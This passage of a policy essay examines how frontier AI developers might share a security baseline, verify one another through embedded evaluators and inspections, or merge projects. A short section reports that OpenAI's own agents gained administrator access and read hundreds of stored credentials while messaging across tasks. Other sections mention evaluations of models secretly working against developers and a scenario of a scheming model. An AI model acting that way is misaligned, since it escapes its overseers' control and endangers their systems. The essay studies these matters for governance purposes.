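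A common security standard carries more risk, because competitors can use one to keep out a rival. In the 1980s, steel companies packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its code. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube* (1988) that they were not immune from antitrust law. Expelling a member isn't automatically illegal, but under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) it becomes much harder to defend if the group controls something that companies need to compete. A coalition that included the largest cloud hosts might well have that control.

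Capability ceilings and restrictions on a weaker member are the most exposed to antitrust challenge, since they are agreements between competitors about what each may produce. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A coalition could argue that its rules prevent theft and leave competition otherwise intact. That is plausible for a security standard but harder to maintain for a limit on C's training.

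A law that imposed the baseline would avoid most of this, because the companies would be obeying a regulator rather than making an agreement among themselves. But a law can still favour large companies, which David Sacks and other critics call regulatory capture. Suppose the baseline costs $100 million a year, another invented figure. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $500 million. Established developers would also have helped write the requirements, probably around protections they already had.

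One reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal applies only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This protects most newcomers. But if a small company found a cheap way to build a frontier model, it would still be exempt and could become the coalition's weakest link. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as training gets cheaper. A company would then face the full cost only once it had something valuable enough to steal.

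A small developer could also rent space that already meets the baseline instead of building its own. This would lower the barrier to entry, but the developer would still have to vet its staff and might have to rent from a competitor.

Developers who publish their weights have a different complaint, since a coalition would have to forbid them to publish their best models. Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, has campaigned against restrictions on open weights. In July 2026 it formed an alliance with Microsoft, IBM, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies to develop open security tools. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported Nvidia's letter on open models but stayed out of the alliance. A coalition could answer part of the complaint by restricting only models near its ceiling, since publishing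 a much weaker model gives outsiders little they couldn't get elsewhere.

The charge is harder to answer if the largest developers write and enforce the baseline themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, names FINRA as the model, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The three AI companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their body could not compel a poorly protected rival to join, and without a supervising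 agency, a rival it treated unfairly could appeal only to the courts.

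## How could members check one another, and does checking create new exposure?

A security baseline is worth little if the weakest member can simply claim to meet it. The bodies that set security baselines for banks and American defence contractors both relied at first on the firms' own reports, and both later decided that this was not enough.

### Banks and the SWIFT network

In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent orders in its name over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh recovered only a small part of it in the years that followed. The thieves had exploited weak security at one SWIFT customer,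 whose messages other banks trusted, while SWIFT's own network worked as intended.

Until 2017, SWIFT left security to its roughly 11,000 customers. That year it published 27 controls, made 16 mandatory, and gave every customer until the end of the year to report how far it complied. SWIFT announced that 89% had reported by the deadline, and 94% by the end of 2018. It added that the 89% accounted for more than 99% of its traffic. But thieves need only one poorly protected customer, and it can be one with little traffic. The percentages also show only how many customers reported, and a bank could file a report without anyone checking it.

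SWIFT could put pressure on the rest. Customers could ask to see one another's reports before doing business, and SWIFT could give the names of those that fell short to their financial supervisors. From 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, it required an independent assessment to support each annual report. This standard of independence is modest, since a bank can use its own internal auditors if they do not answer to the people who run the controls. SWIFT also kept raising the baseline, which included 25 mandatory controls by 2024.

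### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department relied on self-reporting for longer. Contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but the department mostly didn't check whether they had. Early in 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government stole 614 gigabytes of material from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new anti-ship missile, the Washington Post reported that June. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a small sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently take basic precautions, such as requiring strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses.

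A contractor's self-assessment can be far from the truth. In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 on the department's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. The next year a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP corrected its official score only in 2023, after a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019, redesigned in 2021 and began writing into contracts on 10 November 2025. For the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves. Under the schedule, contracts with sensitive information will normally require certification by an outside assessor from 10 November 2026. A year later, the most sensitive work will also require assessment by the government, and the programme will take full effect in November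 2028. The department expects more than 70,000 companies to need an outside assessor's certificate, but only a few hundred had one when the first contracts included the rule. Outside checks will become routine almost nine years after the deadline for meeting the requirements.

For both SWIFT's member banks and defence contractors, self-reporting was quick to introduce and showed them what the rules required, but it did not reveal which reports were false. The sanctions mattered as much as the assessments, because a bank can hardly operate internationally without SWIFT and a defence contractor has one main customer. AI developers have no comparable body that they all depend on, unless their cloud hosts or a government takes that role.

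The coalition's task is easier in one respect, because it would have perhaps half a dozen members and could send a team to each for months without training thousands of assessors. It is harder in other respects. A bank soon notices missing money and sometimes gets it back, but a developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, so an error in its report could go unnoticed. CMMC's 110 requirements are also meant to protect unclassified information, so they fall well short of SL5. And an assessor at a developer, unlike one at a bank, could learn a lot that would be worth millions to its rivals.

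### Evaluators at Anthropic

The embedded evaluator is the nearest thing to such a team at an AI developer. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026. Six days later the press reported that the company had chosen the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work of testing models, their safeguards and whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic promised evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" but said that many details were still open, including what they should see and how they should report it.

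Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it evaluates. Accenture may not meet that test, since it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

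METR, which is paying for its own work, received more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October six METR staff received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

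METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out a narrow review and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August risk report on that basis. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access. So although Accenture had been promised employee-level access in September, only METR had it a month later.

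According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away. A coalition that relied on embedded evaluators would want each member to give up both powers.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

Altman matched Amodei's pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements that let four assessors see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the company, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

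| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
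| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. One limit is that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Another is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

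In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed the choice of assessors and their work but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He thinks Anthropic has fallen short too. In his account, both companies let evaluators in and then found full access expensive and annoying to provide, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

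Negotiations in October point the same way. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that both developers sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and also worried that evaluators might take those secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed within days, and the terms that METR and Anthropic announced a week later are much better than those in the report.

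None of the tasks announced at either company is to find out whether a thief could steal the weights. METR's remit at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and the company's practices, so it could include that question, but the others are there to study how models behave. A coalition could use the same offices, contracts and publication rules to check its security baseline, but it would need to send different specialists and ask to see different things.

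Staff numbers also limit how much members can check. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### When an inspection reveals too much

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, when both could usually save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer of them. They propose that this is because an agreement needs inspections, and an inspection that proves a state is complying may also show its rival how to attack it.

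Let v be the least that inspectors must see in order to catch cheating, and s the most that a state can show without endangering itself. If v is no greater than s, the two sides can agree on something in between. If v is greater than s, they go on arming, even if both would honestly keep an agreement. (This is a simplification of their model, in which a state also weighs the cost of arming.)

They find the trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these cases make up almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. Iraq had particular reason to distrust inspectors. The United States and Britain bombed the country, and weeks later, in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to listen in on Iraqi communications.

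Three cases cannot prove that the trade-off explains most failures of arms control, because rivals also fail to agree for other reasons, and cases in which they never seriously negotiated leave little evidence. Still, the argument applies quite directly to AI developers, who face the trade-off twice. To prove that it respects the capability ceiling, a developer has to show how fast its models are improving and why, and to prove that it meets the security baseline, it has to show how it protects them.

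METR had difficulty checking the pace of Anthropic's AI development in the autumn of 2026. It studied about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviewed employees. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also said the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

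Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

The second reason shows the trade-off most clearly. Other members of a slowdown would want to know what is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that information would also help an outsider most. The first reason is less convincing as grounds for withholding information from the public, since the company was preparing to sell shares that same month. An outsider can't tell how much of the material was redacted for each reason. METR knows what the redacted passages contain, so a coalition could rely on its judgement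 without seeing them. The coalition would then be trusting the evaluator instead of the developer.

The trade-off is sharper for security, because a full account of a developer's defences would directly help a thief. But a weakness stops being useful to a thief once the developer repairs it, whereas a training method stays useful to a rival for much longer. An evaluator could therefore delay publication until after the repair and lose little.

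### One evaluator, several developers

An evaluator that works for several members can judge them all by the same standard, but it also collects their secrets in one place. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single study in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information from those companies. Accenture's deal with Anthropic is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles.

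Attackers have already targeted METR, which disclosed two incidents in a post of 31 August (METR, 2026). In March, someone stole a researcher's credential for publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of computing that a developer had given METR for free. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began a sustained campaign against METR. During the same period, some output from unreleased or otherwise restricted models was accidentally accessible from outside. An independent researcher found and reported the fault.

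METR believes that nobody took anything sensitive in either incident, and its outside security consultant confirmed the findings on the first. METR keeps its most sensitive information, such as developers' architectures and training processes, behind separate barriers. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones. But both incidents happened at an evaluator that had invested in security, and a state would try harder than these hackers did.

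Whether checking is worth this risk depends on how likely it is to uncover a problem. Take the three developers again, at a common ceiling, with A and B each facing a 5% chance of a theft in any year. C reports that it has cut its own risk from 30% to 5%, and the others cannot tell whether this is true. They can hire one evaluator to check everybody, but the evaluator has a 3% chance each year of a breach that exposes all three models. (These numbers are invented too, and the last assumption is harsh, because an evaluator who uses a model does not normally hold a copy of its weights.)

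| | Chance of at least one theft if C's report is true | If C's report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| The evaluator always finds the problem and C fixes it | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| This happens only half the time | 16.8% | 27.8% |

The evaluator adds two and a half percentage points of risk with no benefit if C has told the truth, but a good evaluator removes twenty if C has not. Using the evaluator therefore lowers the coalition's expected risk if it thinks the chance that C's report is false is above about 11%. That threshold rises to 22% if the evaluator succeeds only half the time, and to 38% if the evaluator is perfect but its own risk is 10% instead of 3%. After MORSECORP, a coalition might reasonably put the chance of a false report above 11%, but it should want to know a good deal about an evaluator's security before accepting one with a 10% risk.

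The developers' own suggestions address a different worry, that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Such a leak would also harm the coalition if the rival had poor security. According to The Indian Express, the developers have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks harder, but employees are less likely to speak freely with an observer in the room. And if no evaluator can work at two companies at once, nobody can compare the companies at the same moment, unless separate teams from one organisation report to someone who sees only their conclusions.

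Members could also test one another's models without an evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later came close to a further agreement. Each company only needs to send questions to the other's model, so no third party collects the secrets of both. Such a test could reveal a model more capable than the ceiling allows, if its owner offers the right model for testing, but it would not show how well the owner guards the weights.

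### Checks that reveal less

Arms control suggests that inspectors can sometimes learn one fact and nothing else. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid their design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a measurement that would show whether a warhead matched a genuine one without recording anything about either. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these methods reduce v, the amount that inspectors must see.

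For AI, the simplest equivalent of counting warheads is counting chips. The computing that a training run can use is at most

C = N × F × u × T

where N is the number of chips, F the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and T the time in seconds. Suppose the coalition's ceiling allows 10²⁷ operations for a training run, and a member has 100,000 chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% of full speed. It would need 289 days to reach the limit. An inspector who had confirmed the number and type of chips could therefore rule out a violation during a six-month slowdown without looking at any model.

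With a million chips, the same member would need only 29 days. The inspector would then have to know what the chips were doing, since most of them might be serving customers. A chip count also doesn't measure progress in methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after six months a member could use the same computing to get results that would previously have taken 1.7 times as much. A member might also keep chips at a site the inspector doesn't know about.

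*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what a developer's chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short string of digits from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The developer would later hand over a record of its training runs, and an inspector would repeat small parts of them to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. Because the record contains weights and data, the inspection would have to happen on computers that both sides trust and that cannot send anything out.

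The inspector could check a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a secret run uses a share f of a developer's chips and the inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of missing the run is (1 − f)ⁿ. If the run used a tenth of the chips, 50 checks would miss it about once in 200 attempts. If it used a hundredth, 50 checks would miss it 61% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 to bring that below 5%. Large violations are much easier to catch than small ones, which suits a ceiling meant to stop very large training runs.

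A developer could in principle prove what it had done without handing over any records. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes such proofs for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but making one took 15 minutes for each step of training. If the time grew only in proportion to the model's size, a single step for a model with a trillion weights would take nearly three years, and training takes many thousands of steps. Better methods and more machines would reduce this time, but the reduction would have to be enormous to make the proofs practical for a model that large.

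Confidential computing is closer to practical use. A chip that supports it can sign a statement about which software it is running, so a member could show that its weights stay inside protected hardware and that only approved programs access them. That would help with both the security baseline and the ceiling. However, in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could forge these statements for the main chipmakers' products with equipment costing under $1,000. This is a greater problem for a coalition than for cloud customers, because the member under inspection has physical access to the machines, whereas in the cloud it is usually a host the customer trusts.

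In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed the full range of ways governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI without revealing secrets. They described six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. A coalition therefore could not count on the hardware for a slowdown that started in 2027.

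All of these methods suit the ceiling better than the security baseline. Financial regulation is a more useful model for security than arms control. Since January 2025 the European Union has required its most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. One authority oversees the test and issues a certificate that other authorities can accept, so they do not have to share the details of the firm's weaknesses. A coalition could similarly have an outside team try to reach a worthless file that the developer guards exactly as it guards its weights, and tell the other members only whether the team succeeded.

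Even a pass-or-fail result is sensitive. If the outsider hears that C has failed, it knows where to attack, so members should probably learn of a failure only after C has had a few weeks to repair it. A pass must be reported with the test's limits, because a team that spends three months and a few million dollars can imitate criminals well but not a state prepared to spend a billion. The test could establish something like SL3 with reasonable confidence. For the top two levels, members would have to infer from buildings, staff rules and equipment that a state's attack would probably fail.

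The remaining approaches rely on people and need no new technology. An employee can tell an evaluator that a forbidden training run took place, or that nobody follows the rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights, without disclosing any weights or methods. In its October proposal, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff for its assessments. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo a month later, OpenAI chooses whom Apollo meets, and Apollo can generally publish what those people say only if OpenAI confirms it.

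## Would merging projects be safer than coordinating separate ones?

Each developer in a coalition adds a site that thieves can target and evaluators have to check. There would be fewer sites if some developers closed their own projects and used their staff, computers or models to help another project, an arrangement known as merge-and-assist. One leading developer has promised since 2018 to do this under certain conditions.

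### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), when it was still a non-profit research group. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

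The Charter doesn't specify who estimates that chance. If OpenAI estimates a rival's chance at 40% and the rival estimates it at 70%, the rival will think the promise applies and OpenAI will not. OpenAI would presumably also decide whether the rival's values and safety work were good enough.

It is also unclear what assistance would involve. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a matter of helping other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. OpenAI could do that by lending a few safety researchers. The Charter suggests something larger, since it refers to assisting the project.

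The clause also doesn't require the other project to be secure. A project could share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously but still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI would then be sending its people and knowledge to the coalition's least secure member.

The trigger became vaguer in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* relays an Axios report that OpenAI president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added that he personally thought AGI had arrived. If OpenAI already has AGI, no other project can reach it first, so the clause can never apply.

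### Does OpenAI still stand by it?

OpenAI's first plan for becoming a more conventional company, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the Charter be included before they would agree not to object to the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new for-profit company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but pointed out that the Charter's promise to stop and assist would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

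Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not mention stepping aside for anyone. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes beyond what Altman wrote, because he did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

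In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that the promise still held, and to describe any preparations for keeping it. OpenAI argued in its essay of 30 November that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is hard to reconcile with leaving the field to a rival. The promise still formally stands, but a coalition would be unwise to rely on it.

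OpenAI's directors could not merge the company with another immediately, even if they wanted to. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's non-profit parent must approve any sale of the company's material assets in writing, and must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. That notice period alone is more than a tenth of a six-month slowdown. Lending computers to another project would probably require neither the approval nor the notice.

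On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They could therefore choose to help a rival at a loss if doing so counted as a safety or security question. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines these questions.

### What a merger can move

A developer can assist another project without giving up its independence, or it can disappear into that project altogether.

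| Form of merging | What moves | What can still leak from the old project |
|---|---|---|
| Lending computing power | Chips, or time on them | Everything: models, methods and staff knowledge |
| Moving staff | People and the methods they know | Old models, and the knowledge of those who stay |
| Pooling weights on one secured site | The members' models | Methods, and any copy left behind |
| Forming a single company | Whatever the new company keeps | The knowledge of staff who leave, and any copy left behind |
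| Forming a state-run project | The same, under government security rules | The same |

Lending computing power gives the fewest new people access to the stronger project's secrets. But if the stronger project runs its best model in the lender's data centre, a breach there could expose that model. The lender could reduce this risk by handing over the whole site and withdrawing its own administrators, or by lending chips only for work on weaker models. Either way, the lender's own model weights remain as easy to steal as before unless it deletes them or moves them somewhere better protected.

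Staff can help the stronger project more than chips can, particularly if it lacks people who know how to test a model's safety. But new staff also bring risks that are harder to see. An engineer who moves from C to A has passed only C's vetting, which may have been light, and needs access to A's systems to be useful. If hundreds of engineers arrive in the same month, A's security team must either make them wait or give them access before it has finished checking them.

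Storing all the members' model weights at one shared site goes further than having a stronger member host a weaker member's weights, because even the well-protected members give up their own storage. Pooling can eliminate several poorly guarded sites at once, and the members can spend their security budgets on one set of buildings. But each company's engineers still have to work with its model, so the shared site has insiders from every company, hired under different standards.

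A single company could apply one standard to everyone and dismiss anyone who ignored it. But the merger would face antitrust review, and mergers usually make some people redundant. A researcher laid off from C still knows C's methods and may find work with an outsider, whereas in a coalition of separate companies the same researcher would probably have stayed at C.

A state can do things that no company can, such as running full background investigations and using its intelligence services to learn who is planning an attack. But governments lose secrets too. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. A government might be able to protect three or four companies to a high standard without merging them. The state's abilities are therefore a reason to seek government help,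 but they support a merger only if the government can't provide that help to several sites.

In all five forms, the old copies matter as much to security as the new site. Developers keep backups and checkpoints, often with several cloud hosts. Until someone finds and deletes every copy at B and C, moving their models to A only adds another place to steal them from.

Joining two companies' networks is also dangerous because one of them may already have an undetected intruder. This was the case at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the intruders were the company's own agents. Not For Private Gain recounts that they gained administrator access to internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. As early as May, staff had seen agents from separate tasks exchanging messages but had not understood what it meant. A developer that had connected its systems to OpenAI's in June might have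 given those agents a way in.

### One site or three?

Developers A, B and C are again at a common ceiling, with annual theft risks of 5%, 5% and 30%. Suppose they merge at A's site. The move carries a one-off 10% chance of theft, because copies are in transit and new staff are arriving. Afterwards, the merged site has the same 5% annual risk that A had alone. As before, the numbers are invented.

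| | Chance of a theft within six months | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with C at 30% | 20.5% | 60.1% |
| Separate, with C improved to 5% | 7.4% | 26.5% |
| Merged, with a 5% annual risk after the move | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| Merged, with a 15% annual risk after the move | 17.0% | 35.0% |

Merging is better than leaving C as it is, even if the slowdown lasts only six months. If the coalition can instead quickly improve C, so that each of the three developers has a 5% yearly risk of theft, the better option depends on how long the slowdown lasts. After t years, the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.95³ᵗ for three separate developers and 1 − 0.9 × 0.95ᵗ for the merged project. The two are equal after just over a year. In a shorter slowdown, merging is riskier because the lower yearly risk doesn't have time to make up for the 10% risk of theft during the move.

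The last row accounts for attackers putting more effort into a richer target, as they do with a shared cloud host. If that raises the merged site's annual risk to 15%, merging is riskier over any period than keeping three well-protected developers separate.

The case for merging is stronger against a determined state. In the earlier example of such an attacker, the coalition still faced a 93.6% annual risk of theft after C had caught up with A and B. Moving everything to A would reduce that to 60%. Even if the state's extra effort raised the risk to 80%, the merged project would still be safer, leaving aside the risk of the move. If the government could cut the annual risk at each site it protected to 20%, three sites would face a 48.8% annual chance of at least one theft, compared with 20% for a single site.

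The calculation for methods is different because each company has probably discovered things the others have not. Suppose 200 people at each of three companies know their company's methods, each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of passing them to an outsider, and each company's methods would advance the outsider by four months. The chance that at least one of the 600 people leaks methods in a given year is 5.8%, and the outsider's expected gain is about 0.23 months a year.

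If the companies merge and all 600 people learn everything, the chance of a leak is still 5.8%, but whoever leaks can give away 12 months' worth of methods. The expected loss triples to 0.70 months. Halving the number of people who know the methods lowers it to 0.35 months. To match the separate companies, the project would have to limit the methods to about 200 people, and the 400 it excluded would still remember what they had already learned. It could instead keep the three sets of methods apart, but it would lose some of the cooperation that justified merging.

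### Plans for a single project

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes how AI projects might merge. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American developer, whose security is still too weak to stop a state. Later that year, OpenBrain finds signs that a newer model is working against it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee overseeing the project decides to slow down.

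The Chinese developer DeepCent is close behind, so the pause threatens the American lead. In response, the president uses emergency economic powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20% to about 50%. Outside safety researchers also join the company, which rebuilds its models so that people can supervise them more easily.

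The scenario mostly moves chips, and so avoids giving five companies' staff access to the best model. It also removes five possible targets, provided the closed projects' models are properly secured or destroyed. The authors do not dwell on that or on how OpenBrain takes over unfamiliar data centres safely. The consolidation comes too late to undo the theft, which had already given DeepCent much of its strength. Its main benefit is extra computing power, which lets OpenBrain spend time on safety without falling behind. (The authors say that they do not recommend the course of action in this ending.)

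In that ending, a small group of officials and executives controls the most powerful AI in the world. Concentration of power is also the main objection to a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad for this reason. The objection would apply even if the project were perfectly secure, and arguably more strongly, since a project that nobody can steal from has no rival to restrain it. Forethought recommends working to improve whichever arrangement comes about and does not want to make a single project more likely.

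A coalition of separate companies avoids concentrating power in one organisation, an advantage that the theft calculations leave out. Its members would have reason to prefer a merger only if they expected it to reduce theft enough to justify that concentration.

Proposals for an international project try to spread that power among governments. To coordinate the leading developers, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. In either case, OpenAI expected the world to need an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects and impose restrictions, including on their "levels of security", but it did not suggest what those levels should be.

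*Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes making one international body the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. It lists high security among the body's defining features. A worldwide monopoly would leave only one legal project to steal from, but a government that joined in order to steal could send spies as staff. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives more institutional detail and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It belongs to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

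### Klaus Fuchs and the British Mission

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was partly the result of a merger. Britain had started work on a bomb before the United States committed to building one. In August 1943 the two governments agreed in Quebec to combine their efforts. British scientists began moving to America that December, including Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviet Union.

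Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report that he was a communist, but gave it little weight because it came from Nazi Germany's consulate in Bristol. MI5 allowed him to work on the British bomb project in 1941. He offered his help to Soviet intelligence the same year, so he was already an experienced spy when he reached the United States.

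General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the British to assure him that they had investigated each member of their mission as carefully as the Americans investigated their own staff. According to his memoirs, they gave him that assurance. The Americans accepted it and did not investigate Fuchs themselves.

They badly needed the newcomers. In New York, Fuchs worked on the theory of a plant for separating uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where a British-led group had taken over calculations for the plutonium bomb. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, later called the British contribution to its work essential.

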